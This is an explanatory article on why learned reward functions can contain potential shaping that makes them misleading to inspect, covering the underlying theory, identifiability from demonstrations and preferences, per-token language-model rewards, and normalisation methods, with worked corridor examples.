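# Removing potential shaping from learned rewards before people inspect them

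## How two equivalent rewards can look completely different

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. A reward function gives the agent a number for every step, and training pushes it towards behaviour that earns a high total over time. A programmer can write the reward function for chess or Go by hand, because the rules settle who has won. Nobody knows how to do that for a task like driving in traffic, so researchers fit a function, usually a neural network, to people's demonstrations of the task or their judgements about which of two attempts was better. This function is called a learned reward. It is hard to tell whether it matches the ground-truth reward, which is the one people intended, because outside artificial experiments nobody has the ground truth to compare it with.

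A person can still plot the learned reward and check whether the numbers make sense. But the reward can change on nearly every step without changing the behaviour it favours, so two reward functions that are equivalent as goals for the agent may have plots that look nothing alike. The best-known family of these changes is called potential shaping.

### States, returns and policies

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The environment starts each step in some state s. The agent picks an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. These probabilities are the environment's dynamics. Each step is called a transition, and the reward function gives it a number R(s, a, s′). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness.

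Later rewards count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each later step's reward once more, so the return of a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … is

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

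In a corridor of three states, for example, an agent in state 1 or 2 can move to a neighbouring state or stay where it is. State 3 is absorbing, so the agent never leaves it. The discount factor is 0.9, and the only reward is 1 for moving from state 2 to state 3. From state 2, going right at once earns 1, waiting one step first earns 0.9, and a detour through state 1 delays the reward by two steps and earns 0.81. Going right is therefore optimal, while staying is worse by 0.1 and going left by 0.19. The optimal advantage measures this shortfall from the best action in a state. A plot of the reward makes the task clear at a glance, because the only bright transition is the one into the goal.

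### Why people look at the reward and not only at the agent

The obvious way to test a learned reward is to train an agent on it and watch how the agent behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method, where a rollout is a recorded run of a policy. They point out that an agent may behave badly because training failed, even if the reward is fine, and that the reward may still be wrong when the agent behaves well. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. An agent that can reach A will go there, so the error stays hidden. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the same reward leads the agent to C, the outcome the user likes least.

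In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) add that a major reason to learn a reward, and not just a policy, is to reuse it under different dynamics. Anyone relying on rollouts would have to list those dynamics in advance and train an agent for each, which is rarely feasible.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes a flawed learned reward that still trained agents well. The agent moved through a small grid, which it saw as an 11×11 greyscale image, towards a goal block placed at random in one of two corners. The researchers trained a network to predict the true reward, which was 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. The network predicted it closely, but did so by outputting 1 whenever no goal block was visible. In a second grid, with blocks in both corners, its outputs were badly off, at about 0 on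 reaching a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. In both grids, agents trained on this reward earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the real one, so watching them would not have revealed the flaw. But if the grid also held an object that deletes all goal blocks on contact, the learned reward would favour going straight to it.

The raw output at the goal was wrong by about 1, but this did not affect behaviour in the second grid, because reaching a goal still scored higher than anything else. A person reading raw numbers needs a way to tell which discrepancies matter.

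Michaud and colleagues also make a more general argument for reading rewards, using a story from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A passenger in a strange city cannot predict the driver's turns, but can predict that the car will arrive at the airport. The goal is simpler than the route, and Michaud and colleagues expect this difference to grow as agents become more capable. This is a conjecture, and a neural network that encodes a simple goal can still be hard to understand. But the argument explains why people would rather read the reward than the policy if they could.

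In a small gridworld, one can draw the whole reward function. Jenner and Gleave do this with a heatmap in which each square contains a circle and four triangles. The colour of the circle shows the reward for staying on that square, and the colour of each triangle shows the reward for leaving in that direction. Potential shaping makes the heatmap misleading, because people naturally take good colours to mark what the agent should do and bad colours to mark what it should avoid.

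### What potential shaping adds, and why it cancels

Let the potential Φ be any function that gives each state a number. Potential shaping adds a difference of potentials to the reward of every transition:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping changes the reward for each transition by adding the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracting the potential of the state it leaves. Gleave and colleagues, in the slides for a talk on their paper, describe this as "moving reward in time".

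Potential shaping began as a way to help agents learn faster. When the real reward arrives only at the end of a long task, a designer may add bonuses along the way, but naive bonuses can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of course slides, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for every step and gains 100 at the goal, without discounting. If each step in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back together yield 2 − 1 = 1, so riding in circles forever yields more reward than reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, whose learning cyclist circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes the problem. The total bonus then depends only on where the bicycle is, and a round trip loses 2, as it did without the bonus.

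Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding any bonus of this form leaves the optimal policies unchanged. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had already established a similar result in 1975 under the name "transformation method".

The proof is a short piece of bookkeeping. Along a trajectory the shaping terms, each with its discount, are

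γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), then γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂), and so on.

When the discounted shaping terms are added up, the positive part of each term cancels the negative part of the next. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, so the total change in the return is −Φ(s₀). The agent's actions can't affect its starting state, so every policy from a given start gains or loses the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change. The argument doesn't depend on the dynamics, so it holds in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor.

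Klassen's slides derive the same conclusion one state at a time. The Bellman equation sets the optimal Q(s, a) equal to the expected value of the step's reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state, s′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the expectation, gives the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q(s, a). Shaping therefore lowers every Q-value in a state by the same Φ(s), and the differences between actions stay the same. *Reward Shaping* concludes that advantages are unchanged. A policy within some margin of optimal before shaping is within the same margin afterwards.

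The potential doesn't have to be sensible for this to hold. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses potentials that estimate how near a state is to the goal, and the ranking of policies stays the same even where the estimate is wrong, provided that the potential is zero in every terminal state when episodes are finite. This is reassuring for training but bad for a person who has to read the resulting reward, because an arbitrary potential can add arbitrary numbers to it.

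### The corridor with a misleading potential

Return to the three states, and take Φ = (0, −5, −10), a potential that falls as the agent approaches the goal. With γ = 0.9 the rewards become:

| Transition | Original reward | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 1→2 | 0 | −4.5 − 0 = −4.5 | −4.5 |
| 2→1 | 0 | 0 + 5 = +5 | +5 |
| 2→2 | 0 | −4.5 + 5 = +0.5 | +0.5 |
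| 2→3 | 1 | −9 + 5 = −4 | −3 |
| 3→3 | 0 | −9 + 10 = +1 | +1 |

In the last column, the rewards for moving towards the goal are −4.5 and then −3, while the reward for retreating from state 2 is 5, the largest number in the table. A reasonable inspector who saw only this column would report that the designers had trained in an aversion to the goal.

The returns still rank the moves from state 2 in their original order. State 3 now gives a reward of 1 on every step forever, so the return from there is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Going right from state 2 yields −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6. Staying for one step and then going right yields 0.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.9. Going left yields 5 at once, but coming back gives −4.5, and the total with the best play afterwards is 5.81. These are the original returns of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 with −Φ(2) = 5 added to each, so staying is still worse than going right by 0.1, and going left by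 0.19. A heatmap would rank the three moves in the reverse order because it shows only their immediate rewards of −3, 0.5 and 5.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that shaping can be positive on some or even all steps around a cycle, but that no policy can raise its return by looping. This corrects the way people sometimes remember the theorem, as a claim that shaping adds up to zero around a cycle. In the corridor, an agent that stays in state 2 forever collects +0.5 on every step, for a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. An agent that shuttles between states 2 and 1 forever collects +5, −4.5, +5, −4.5 and so on, which also has a discounted total of 5. Every policy that starts in state 2 receives the same 5 from shaping, and the policy that goes right also receives the real reward of 1.

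Shaping can change how a reward looks by any amount. With a potential a hundred times larger, the move into the goal scores −399 and the retreat to state 1 scores +500. The reward of 1, which is all that matters in the corridor, would be invisible on any colour scale wide enough to show the other values. Going right would still be optimal, by the same margin of 0.1.

### No other added term is safe everywhere

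Unless an inspector assumes more about the environment, potential shaping is the only added term they can safely ignore, because Ng and colleagues proved that adding any other term to a reward can change the optimal policy. As Gleave and colleagues state the result, for any other term there are some reward and some dynamics for which the old and new sets of optimal policies have no policy in common.

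The words "some reward and some dynamics" matter because a change that is not potential shaping can still preserve the optimal policy in a particular task. Suppose someone adds a penalty of 0.5 for staying in state 1 of the corridor. This is not potential shaping, but the optimal policy does not change, because an optimal agent never stays in state 1. Now suppose the original reward had also given 0.2 for each step of staying in state 1. Staying there forever would have been worth 2, against 0.9 for walking to the goal. With the penalty, the agent loses 0.3 on each such step and should leave, so the same penalty now changes the optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies in one given task, which includes more than shaping.

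The 1999 converse has a practical weakness, which is that its proof allows for every conceivable dynamics, including those where any action might lead from any state to any other. People usually know more than that about the environment. Someone inspecting a reward for a gridworld may not know where the walls are or whether moves sometimes fail, but can rule out teleportation across the grid. That knowledge might make further additions to the reward safe.

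*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) identifies a large class of cases in which only potential shaping is safe to add. The paper starts from a list of transitions that might be possible and requires distinguishing actions. Whenever the list allows moves from s to two different next states, there must be two different actions, one that can lead to the first state and one that can lead to the second. Some environment consistent with the list then lets the agent choose between them. The corridor meets this condition, since left, stay and right lead to different places, and so does an ordinary gridworld with unknown walls. If the condition holds, the discount factor is below 1 and rewards are bounded, an added term is safe for every reward and all dynamics consistent with the list only if it is potential shaping with a bounded potential.

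To see roughly why, take a reward that is zero everywhere, so that all policies tie. A safe addition F must keep them tied, so where the agent has a real choice of where to go, all infinite trajectories from a state s must have the same return G(s) under F. Then G(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γG(s′) for every transition, and setting Φ(s) = −G(s) gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping. Jenner and colleagues compare potential shaping to a conservative force field such as gravity, where the energy needed to move between two places does not depend on the path.

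When the environment is uncertain, an inspector should therefore treat rewards that differ only by potential shaping as the same. Many researchers, including Gleave and colleagues, also ignore multiplication by a positive number, since doubling every reward doubles every return and changes no ranking. Adding the same constant c to the reward for every transition needs no separate rule when γ is below 1, because a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state has the same effect. With γ = 0.9, for example, a potential of −10 in every state adds 1 to the reward for every transition.

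### Four heatmaps of a 3×3 grid

Gleave and colleagues drew heatmaps of hand-designed rewards on a 3×3 grid, with the same circles and triangles that Jenner and Gleave later used for larger grids. Two of these rewards, Sparse and Dense, differ only by potential shaping and a change of scale, so they have the same optimal policies in every environment on that grid, whatever the walls or the noise. But a reader who saw the heatmaps side by side would take them for different tasks, because Sparse is blank over most of the grid and Dense is not. The distance between the two rewards is 0 on EPIC, a measure from 0 to 1 that Gleave and colleagues designed to ignore shaping and positive scaling.

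Gleave and colleagues marked the optimal actions on their published heatmaps in bold on a hatched background, which is information an inspector would not normally have. They computed these actions for a discount factor of 0.99 and moves that always succeed. This is easy on nine squares, but finding the optimal actions for a learned reward in a large environment means solving the task. That takes a lot of computation and is unreliable, and people hoped to avoid it by looking at the reward.

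Path and Cliff, another pair from the same set, show the opposite danger, that two rewards can produce the same behaviour without being equivalent. When every move goes where the agent intends, both have the same optimal policy, which runs along the middle row, so someone who watched an agent trained on each might well call the rewards equivalent. But Cliff penalises entering the bottom row. Once the agent has a substantial chance of slipping sideways, its best route under Cliff moves up to the top row, farther from the penalty. Path gives it no such reason to avoid the bottom row. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

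## Why learned rewards contain shaping: what the training data leave undetermined

A learned reward can acquire a misleading potential without anyone adding it deliberately, as someone did in the corridor example. Training fits the reward to people's choices, and many equivalent rewards predict the same choices. The one that training produces depends on the network's initial weights, architecture and regularisation, none of which is related to the task.

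Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward the most common kinds of data leave. They assume unlimited data, so collecting more data of the same kinds would not remove any of this ambiguity.

### Demonstrations leave one free number per state

Inverse reinforcement learning means fitting a reward to demonstrations. A demonstrator who always takes the best action reveals very little. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a constant reward makes every action optimal, and so fits any demonstrations at all. Researchers therefore usually assume a demonstrator who is somewhat random, and who maximises the return plus λ times the entropy of the policy, where entropy measures randomness. Better actions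 are then more frequent, and the frequencies carry information about how much better they are:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

V is a smoothed version of the best Q-value in the state. The reward in this model depends only on the state and the action, and E averages over the next state.

Now add c(s) − γE[c(s′)] to the reward, for any function c of the state. The new Q-values are Q(s, a) + c(s). To check this, note that adding c(s′) to every Q-value in s′ raises V(s′) by exactly c(s′), because a common term comes straight out of the logarithm. The right-hand side of the equation for Q becomes

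r(s, a) + c(s) − γE[c(s′)] + γE[V(s′) + c(s′)] = Q(s, a) + c(s)

Q and V both rise by c(s), so their difference, and therefore every action probability, stays the same. The term added to the reward is potential shaping with Φ = −c, averaged over next states. No number of demonstrations from this environment can show whether the learned reward contains this term.

Cao and colleagues proved that nothing else is hidden in this model. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function v of the state. Exactly one reward makes that policy optimal and has v as its value function:

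r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Counting makes this plausible. With n states and k actions in each, a reward has nk entries. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n numbers undetermined. The corridor has six transitions and three independent probabilities, so three numbers are undetermined, one for each state.

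Economists ran into the same problem earlier. In their dynamic discrete choice models, a person receives a payoff plus a random shock for each option, and the economist sees only the choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how the two fields independently arrived at similar mathematics. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two fields' models give identical choice probabilities for one standard distribution of shocks. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with the economic version of the result that payoffs producing the same choices, under the same dynamics and discount factor, differ only by a potential.

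The same ambiguity exists when states and actions are continuous, as in robot control. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, for tasks of fixed length. Two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping, plus arbitrary changes where the demonstrator has zero probability of going. The potential may vary from one time step to the next. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the weight changes that the data leave undetermined are the directions in which the fitting loss is flat. These directions are the same whatever the current weights, so a developer could in principle look for them by computing the loss's second derivatives.

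For example, suppose that a demonstrator in the corridor has λ = 0.1 and the original reward of 1 for entering state 3. Solving the equations gives V(1) = 1.014 and V(2) = 1.077. From state 2, the demonstrator goes right 47% of the time, stays 34% of the time and goes left 19% of the time. Setting v = 0 in the formula gives the reward λ log π, which is −0.08 for entering the goal and −0.05 for the step before it. This reward reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly, but the goal transition would not stand out in a plot of it.

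### What a second environment adds, and what a new one can break

Cao and colleagues also showed how to reduce the ambiguity. If two demonstrators share a reward but have different discount factors, or act under different dynamics, their policies together can determine the reward up to a constant. The two settings must differ enough for a system of linear equations to have essentially one solution. If they barely meet this condition, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward. It may also be hard to find people who pursue the same goal in two sufficiently different settings.

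Rewards that are equivalent in the original environment may not be equivalent in a new one, because the averaged shaping term depends on the original environment's dynamics. Suppose the corridor's shaped rewards from the misleading potential are assigned to actions, so that going right from state 2 earns −3 and staying there earns 0.5. In a new environment, going right from state 2 fails half the time, leaving the agent there. Going right is still the better choice under the original reward. Under the shaped reward, trying to go right is worth at most 3.75, while staying in state 2 forever is worth 5, so the agent never heads for the goal. If the reward also depended on the next state, the shaping term would change with the new dynamics and the ranking of the actions would stay the same.

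This is an argument for fitting rewards to whole transitions, but such rewards have a further freedom in demonstrations, S′-redistribution.

### Comparing fragments pins down more than comparing whole trajectories

The usual model of preference data assumes that the judge adds up the reward in each of two stretches of behaviour and makes more mistakes when the totals are close. If G₁ and G₂ are the discounted totals, the probability of preferring the first stretch is

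P = exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

where β measures the judge's reliability. Taking log(P/(1 − P)) gives β(G₁ − G₂). With unlimited comparisons and a known β, the data therefore reveal the exact difference between any two totals that the judge compares.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, under this model, comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible transition, so no shaping remains undetermined. Their proof allows fragments of any length, so a single transition can be compared with an empty fragment, whose total reward is 0. That comparison alone determines the transition's reward.

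Comparisons of whole trajectories leave more of the reward undetermined. If the potential Φ has the same value in every starting state, shaping changes both returns by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), which cancels when they are compared. These comparisons therefore can't rule out any shaping of this kind, and they don't constrain the rewards on transitions that the agent can never reach.

The corridor shows how different the two kinds of data are. Suppose that every episode starts in state 2 and that β = 1. Going right at once beats a detour through state 1 by 0.19, with or without the misleading potential. The judge therefore prefers going right with probability 0.55 in both cases, and no number of such comparisons would expose the potential. If the judge sees only the two opening moves, the original reward, which is 1 for going right and 0 for going left, predicts that the judge picks the move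 to the right 73% of the time. The shaped reward, which is −3 for going right and 5 for going left, predicts about 0.03%, so a handful of these comparisons would distinguish the two rewards.

Short fragments don't solve the whole problem, because the result relies on the judge's mistakes following the formula exactly, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Those mistakes provide the information about the size of rewards. A judge who never made any would show only which total is larger, so doubling every reward would leave the judgments unchanged. Practical datasets also tend to pair segments of equal length. Adding the same constant to every reward then changes both totals equally, so the comparisons can't determine the constant. This is harmless in an endless task with γ below 1, but in an undiscounted task with an end, the constant can change whether the optimal policy finishes the task.

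A more basic worry is whether people add up the reward in a clip at all.

### If people judge by regret, the fitted function is an advantage

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which every step has a reward of −1 and each clip lasts two steps. In the first clip the agent moves straight toward the goal, and in the second it ends up two steps farther from the goal than it started. The total reward is −2 in both clips, so someone who judged by total reward would have no preference. Knox and colleagues suspect that their readers prefer the first clip, in which the agent makes better decisions.

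They model such a judge with regret, which is how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. For a single transition, regret is minus the optimal advantage:

A*(s, a) = E[r(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)] − V*(s)

Here V* is the highest expected return available from a state. The probability of preferring one clip has the same form as before, with A* in place of the reward. If the regret model is correct, a developer who assumes that judges add up rewards will run the same fitting code on the same data, but the network they call the reward will estimate the advantage function, A*.

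The formula also shows that the optimal advantage A* is the reward shaped by the potential Φ = V*, averaged over next states. So even perfect data from these judges on single transitions would yield this shaped reward. In the corridor, V* is 0.9, 1 and 0 in the three states. The table compares the original reward with the log-probability reward from the demonstrations and with the optimal advantage.

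| Transition | Original reward | λ log π from demonstrations | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| 1→2 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 2→1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.19 |
| 2→2 | 0 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| 2→3 | 1 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 3→3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In some ways the last column is easier to read than the original reward. Every good move has the top value and every mistake is negative, so a reader can see directly what the agent should do. But the column shows little about what the agent is trying to achieve, because entering the goal has the same value as the step before it and as staying in state 3 afterwards. The advantage also depends on the environment's dynamics, so it may be wrong if the environment changes.

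Ng and colleagues had already singled out V* as an especially helpful potential because it removes the need to plan. The best return from every state becomes 0, and the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. Knox and colleagues tested whether a learned approximation keeps this benefit, using synthetic preferences generated from the regret model in small random gridworlds. With 100,000 noiseless preferences, the standard algorithm Q-learning learned faster from the fitted advantage than from the ground-truth reward, on average over 100 gridworlds, and faster still from the exact advantage.

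The free constant is a weakness of this approximation. The exact advantage has a maximum of 0 in every state, but comparisons of equal-length clips allow all the fitted values to shift up or down by the same amount. If the values around some loop in the gridworld add up to more than 0, an undiscounted agent will circle there forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will hurry to end the episode, whatever the task is.

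Knox and colleagues compared two agents in 1,080 runs. One treated the fitted function as a reward, and the other took the action with the highest fitted advantage. The agents performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, which agent would do better was correctly predicted by the sign of the best loop together with whether the truly optimal policy ends the episode. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

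Adding training clips that continue past the end of an episode, with the agent staying in the terminal state, reduced the problem. The function's maximum in each state moved closer to 0 but did not reach it, and the agents that treated the function as a reward did much better.

These experiments used synthetic preferences, so they show what would happen if people judged by regret. The evidence that people do comes from earlier work by Knox and others, in which the regret model fitted a dataset of human preferences better than the model that adds up rewards. Knox and colleagues do not think regret describes every human preference. A real dataset may well mix judgments based on regret with judgments based on summed rewards, and the fitted function would then be neither the reward nor the advantage.

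### Language models: comparing answers to one prompt leaves an offset

Developers of language models commonly train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The model assigns a score r(x, y) to answer y for prompt x, and the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). Adding any function f(x) of the prompt to every score leaves this difference unchanged, so the comparisons contain no information about f.

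Training the language model does not bring the offset to light either. Usually the goal is a high score with a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from a reference model π_ref. The best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to the score multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the policy stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues proved both facts in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method, DPO, for training the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

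The offset is the simplest form of potential shaping. If the answer ends the episode, Φ(s′) is 0, so γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) reduces to −Φ(x).

The preference data alone therefore do not make scores for different prompts comparable. Suppose two answers to one prompt score 4 and 3, and two answers to another score 1 and −2. The gaps of 1 and 3 predict how often judges would prefer the better answer to each prompt, but the scores do not establish that the worse answer to the first prompt is better than the best answer to the second. Someone who sorts a whole dataset by score, or flags every answer below 0, is relying partly on offsets for each prompt that the data never constrained. Subtracting the average score of several sampled answers to the same prompt removes the offset, but it also removes any comparison between prompts.

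Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion for robots in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*. They trained a network on demonstrations so that its slope shows how the demonstrator's preference changes between nearby actions. Adding up the slopes recovers the differences in preference between actions in a state, but leaves an unknown constant for each state. An exact fit therefore gives an exact ranking of actions within a state, but comparisons across states remain ambiguous.

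Ji and colleagues warn that an offset depending only on the state is not, in general, potential shaping in a task with several steps, because the matching term γΦ(s′) is missing. For example, if a developer adds up a chatbot's scores over a long conversation, a high offset on angry messages would reward the model for making the user angry. Knox and colleagues note that well-known chatbot training methods avoid adding up scores, since they treat each answer as a separate task even within a conversation. They find this hard to justify if the scores are rewards, but it makes sense if the scores are optimal advantages, because the answer with the highest advantage is already the best long-term choice.

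One could also choose a reward model that cannot represent the offset. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer the objective of a language model trained to be less toxic. They pair its continuation of each prompt with one from the original model, then fit a reward that is a weighted sum of features that a fixed encoder computes from the continuation alone. This reward cannot include a term that depends on the prompt. However, it must also give the same continuation the same score after every prompt, so it cannot express that "yes" is a good answer to one question and a terrible answer to another.

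Bou and colleagues infer a distribution over the weights and check that it narrows as data arrive. This is more informative than a single fitted reward, but their measure of narrowing combines all the weights in one number. That number can fall even if some combination of features has the same value for both members of every pair, in which case the comparisons provide no information about that combination's weight.

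### Per-token scores can be almost anything

A person inspecting a reward model may want to see which words raised or lowered the score. The natural display colours each token (a word or piece of a word) by its own reward. Let a state be the prompt plus the tokens so far, and let an action be the next token. The state and action then fully determine the next state, and developers usually take γ = 1. Adding a potential Φ on partial answers changes the reward of a token that takes state s to s′ by Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The total over a finished answer changes by −Φ(x), where x is the prompt alone, and this change cancels when a judge compares two finished answers to x.

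Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and one reward model puts the whole score on the last token. We then add shaping from a potential that is −5 after "It", −1 after "It is", and 0 for the prompt and for finished answers.

| Answer | Token rewards before shaping | Token rewards after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| It is Paris | 0, 0, 1 | −5, 4, 2 |
| It is Lyon | 0, 0, −2 | −5, 4, −1 |

The totals are still 1 and −2. A heatmap of the second column of rewards would mark "It" as the worst token in both answers and "is" as the best. The reader could not tell from comparisons of finished answers that this was wrong, or even less accurate than the first version.

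Comparisons of finished answers are consistent with every way of dividing an answer's score among its tokens. Two token-level rewards that give each finished answer the same total always differ by potential shaping, where the potential of a partial answer is the difference between the two rewards' running totals up to that point. This works because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial answer. In a gridworld, an agent can reach the same square by several routes, and the square's potential has to match the difference in running totals along all of them.

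DPO offers one particular split. It trains the language model directly, and the quantity β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) acts as a reward for each token. Under the same kind of entropy-regularised model as before, with the penalty for leaving the reference model in place of the entropy, the best policy satisfies

β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Rafailov and colleagues developed this token-level reading of DPO in a 2024 follow-up paper. The log-ratio is the token reward shaped by its own value function, much like the advantage in Knox and colleagues' work. A heatmap of the log-ratio shows where the answer's prospects rose or fell. In the example, "Lyon" would be dark because it spoils an answer that could still have been correct. This is useful, but it is not evidence that the training signal rewarded or punished that particular token.

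### Fixing the potential during training

DPO fixes the offset as a by-product, because its policy's probabilities over the possible next tokens must sum to 1 in every state, and only one potential makes that true. A developer can also deliberately choose a condition that fixes the offset.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does this for demonstrations, with a method called GenPQR. The user picks a reference distribution μ over the actions in each state, and states what the average reward under it should be:

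Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s)

Setting g to 0 and spreading μ evenly over the actions makes the rewards in each state average to zero. Putting all of μ on one action fixes that action's reward, and economists call the action an anchor. In a classic model of bus maintenance, the anchor is engine replacement, whose cost the economist already knows.

To see why one such condition per state is enough, start from u = λ log π, which explains the demonstrations with v = 0. Every other candidate is u(s, a) + c(s) − γE[c(s′)]. Averaging over μ and setting the result equal to g gives

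c(s) = g(s) − Σₐ μ(a|s) u(s, a) + γE[c(s′)]

where the expectation now runs over actions from μ as well as next states. With γ below 1 and bounded quantities, this equation has exactly one solution. GenPQR first estimates π by classification, predicting the action from the state. It then finds the Q-values of the policy μ by regression, and these give the normalised reward.

In the corridor, the condition that staying put earns 0 recovers the original reward exactly. The value of c is 1.077 in state 2 and 0 in state 3, so entering the goal earns −0.077 + 1.077 = 1. This works only if the condition is true. Suppose that staying in state 2 actually earned −0.1 and the user declared it to be 0. The recovered rewards for leaving state 2 would both be too high by 1, and the reward for entering it from state 1 would be too low by 0.9. The mistake grows tenfold because changing the reward for staying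 by a given amount requires changing the potential by 1/(1 − γ) times that amount. The resulting error is itself potential shaping, so it could not be detected from the optimal behaviour.

GenPQR also assumes that the demonstrator follows the entropy-regularised model, that every action has positive probability and that the data cover the relevant states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that much of this effort is unnecessary if the goal is only to rank policies in the original environment, because the log-probability reward gives the same differences in value between any two policies. Normalisation matters for predicting behaviour under other dynamics or another discount factor, and for interpreting the reward itself.

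Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, tries to learn the potential instead of declaring it. Fu and colleagues introduced it in 2017. One network learns to tell the demonstrator's transitions from the agent's, while the agent learns to fool it. The classifier computes a score f for each transition and outputs exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)) as the probability that the demonstrator produced it. AIRL splits the score into two learned functions:

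f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The hope is that h absorbs the shaping and leaves g as the reward, which the developer can then keep and inspect. (This g is a learned function, unrelated to the condition in GenPQR.)

Kang examines when that hope is justified. If training reaches its ideal end point, the agent's transitions are indistinguishable from the demonstrator's, and the classifier outputs ½ everywhere. Then f = log π(a|s), the log-probability of the demonstrator's action. With λ = 1, this is the advantage in the entropy-regularised model, so up to this point AIRL has learned only what a direct estimate of the policy would provide. Whether it learns more depends on whether f can be split into g and h in only one way.

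Suppose that the true reward r depends only on the state and that moves are deterministic. Comparing the learned split with the true one gives, for every possible move,

(g − r)(s) − (h − V)(s) + γ(h − V)(s′) = 0

From a given state s, the last term must therefore be the same whichever next state the agent chooses. So h − V has the same value in any two states that the agent can reach from a common predecessor. If a chain of such pairs links all the states, h − V is a constant k everywhere and g equals r + (1 − γ)k, so AIRL has recovered the reward up to a constant.

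The corridor happens to meet these conditions. Its reward is attached to a move, but an equivalent version gives 0.11 for each step spent in state 3 and zero elsewhere. After adjusting for λ, an ideally trained AIRL network would recover that version up to a constant, and a plot would show the goal clearly. If each move also carried a fuel penalty of 0.1, no equivalent reward would depend on the state alone, and g could not represent the task. Letting g also depend on the action would not help, because g could then compensate for any choice of h, and the whole ambiguity would return.

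Kang shows that the other assumptions also matter. When moves are random, the score depends on the next state that happens to occur, while the advantage depends on the average over next states, so an exact match may be impossible. Even a version of AIRL that uses the average requires the actions to vary the next state in enough different ways. If the states fall into groups with no chain linking them, each group can have its own constant. If training stops short of the ideal end point, as it normally does, f is not exactly the advantage.

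Text generation is far from meeting the linking condition. Each partial answer has only one predecessor, so states are linked only if they differ in just their last token, and no chain connects one group of linked states to another. AIRL's split therefore cannot identify token rewards, even in principle. The developer has to choose a convention, such as putting the whole score on the last token, and a heatmap of the result will show both that convention and the judges' preferences.

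## Formulas that give all equivalent rewards one form

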